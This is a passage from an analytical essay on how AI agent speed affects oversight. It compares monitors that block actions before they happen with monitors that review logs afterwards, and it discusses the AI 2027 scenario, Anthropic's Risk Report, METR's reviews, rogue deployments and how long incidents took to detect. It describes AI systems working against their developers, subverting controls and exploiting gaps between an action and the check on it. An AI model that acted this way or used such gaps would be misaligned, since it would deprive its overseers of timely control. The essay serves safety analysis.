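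Errors are a further obstacle, because a faster agent makes its first mistake sooner and is no more likely to finish a project. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has practically no chance of completing 2,000 hours of dependent work. METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives it about a 7% chance, although no data exist for tasks anywhere near that long. Success on ordinary tasks may also be a poor guide to success on a project that other people are trying to prevent.

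This protects people only while time horizons are short and mistakes are visible, and horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months. An agent that fails halfway through a task may already have done damage. Fast agents can also make more attempts per week, though each failed attempt is another chance to catch them.

Oversight can also run faster than human speed. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, and that companies can monitor agents continuously, which would be unacceptable for employees. Dean's forecast assumes that a monitoring model costing about a tenth as much to run checks roughly half of the text. A monitor that must approve an action before it happens makes the agent wait, however fast the agent is, while one that reads logs afterwards leaves a gap between the action and the check.

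### Where the two arguments part

Much of the disagreement is about how much of a harmful project must pass through people, large compute jobs or physical steps. People who imagine a project inside a company's own computers will expect a waiting share near zero, while those who imagine building factories or persuading governments will expect a large one. The table shows that speed makes a great difference in the first case and little in the second.

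*AI 2027* belongs to the first group. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, explains that a rapid improvement in software avoids most real-world bottlenecks, such as factory construction and regulation. The result would be a data center full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. Those systems would still face physical delays, but by then people would be dealing with much more capable opponents.

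How long an agent waits matters less than whether the wait leads someone to check its work. Fable 5 probably spent most of its 8.7-day research run waiting for training jobs, and no person intervened. A large compute job is a safeguard only if someone checks what it is for. Physical steps usually involve suppliers, couriers or laboratory staff, who may ask questions. Approvals send the work directly to a person, but they are the easiest waits for an organization to remove, as software companies have begun to do with code review. Two companies using the same model could therefore face quite different risks.

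In the scenario, researchers do find evidence that the company's most advanced AI is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and the leadership has to decide whether to pause. Algorithmic progress that used to take a year now takes a week, so three weeks of meetings would allow three years' worth of progress. The danger from speed here comes from how long people take to decide after they find evidence of a problem. No monitoring system would remove that danger, but agreeing in advance which findings require a pause could.

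In principle, companies could settle part of this disagreement by measuring how much of their agents' work passes through a person and how long people take to respond to a warning.

### What current risk assessments measure

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is among the most detailed of these assessments. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary, the report is 186 pages long, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and makes its most formal argument about misalignment.

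That argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The headlines of these claims contain no figures for human task time, clock time or agent speed.

The report makes two distinctions that bear on time. It distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones, and monitoring after an action from measures that can block it. Late detection may be tolerable if an action can be reversed, but only a block or a very quick response helps if it can't, and faster agents require quicker responses.

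METR's review of the misalignment chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

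A conclusion that depends on models' limited capabilities can go out of date quickly. The review came out 97 days after 15 July, the date of the models that METR assessed in its companion review of automated research. At the recent rate, time horizons grow about 85% in that time. The finding could still hold for newer models, but someone would have to check.

Anthropic updated its capability threshold for automated research in the August report. METR judged whether the July models had crossed the early warning level as part of its wider study of how much AI accelerates the company's research. This acceleration describes the research speed of the whole company. It could double because agents work faster, because there are more of them, or because they choose better experiments, and each cause would have different consequences for a supervisor deciding when to check on the agents.

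METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to addressing unsupervised operation. This pilot assessed the risk of rogue deployments, roughly agents running without their developer's permission, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Chan and colleagues propose metrics that companies could track continuously, including how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert controls and how well past oversight worked. If companies also recorded when each incident happened and when a person first learned of it, outsiders could calculate how much work an agent might do between those two times.

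The two delays on record suggest starting with faster detection. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip and about seven months to discover the January intrusion. In 72 days, an agent working at human speed, around the clock and without waits, could do 1,728 hours of work, more than ten months of one person's working time. Slowing an agent from ten times human speed to human speed would cut the work it could do before detection by a factor of ten, while finding the problem within one day instead of 72 would cut it by a factor of 72.
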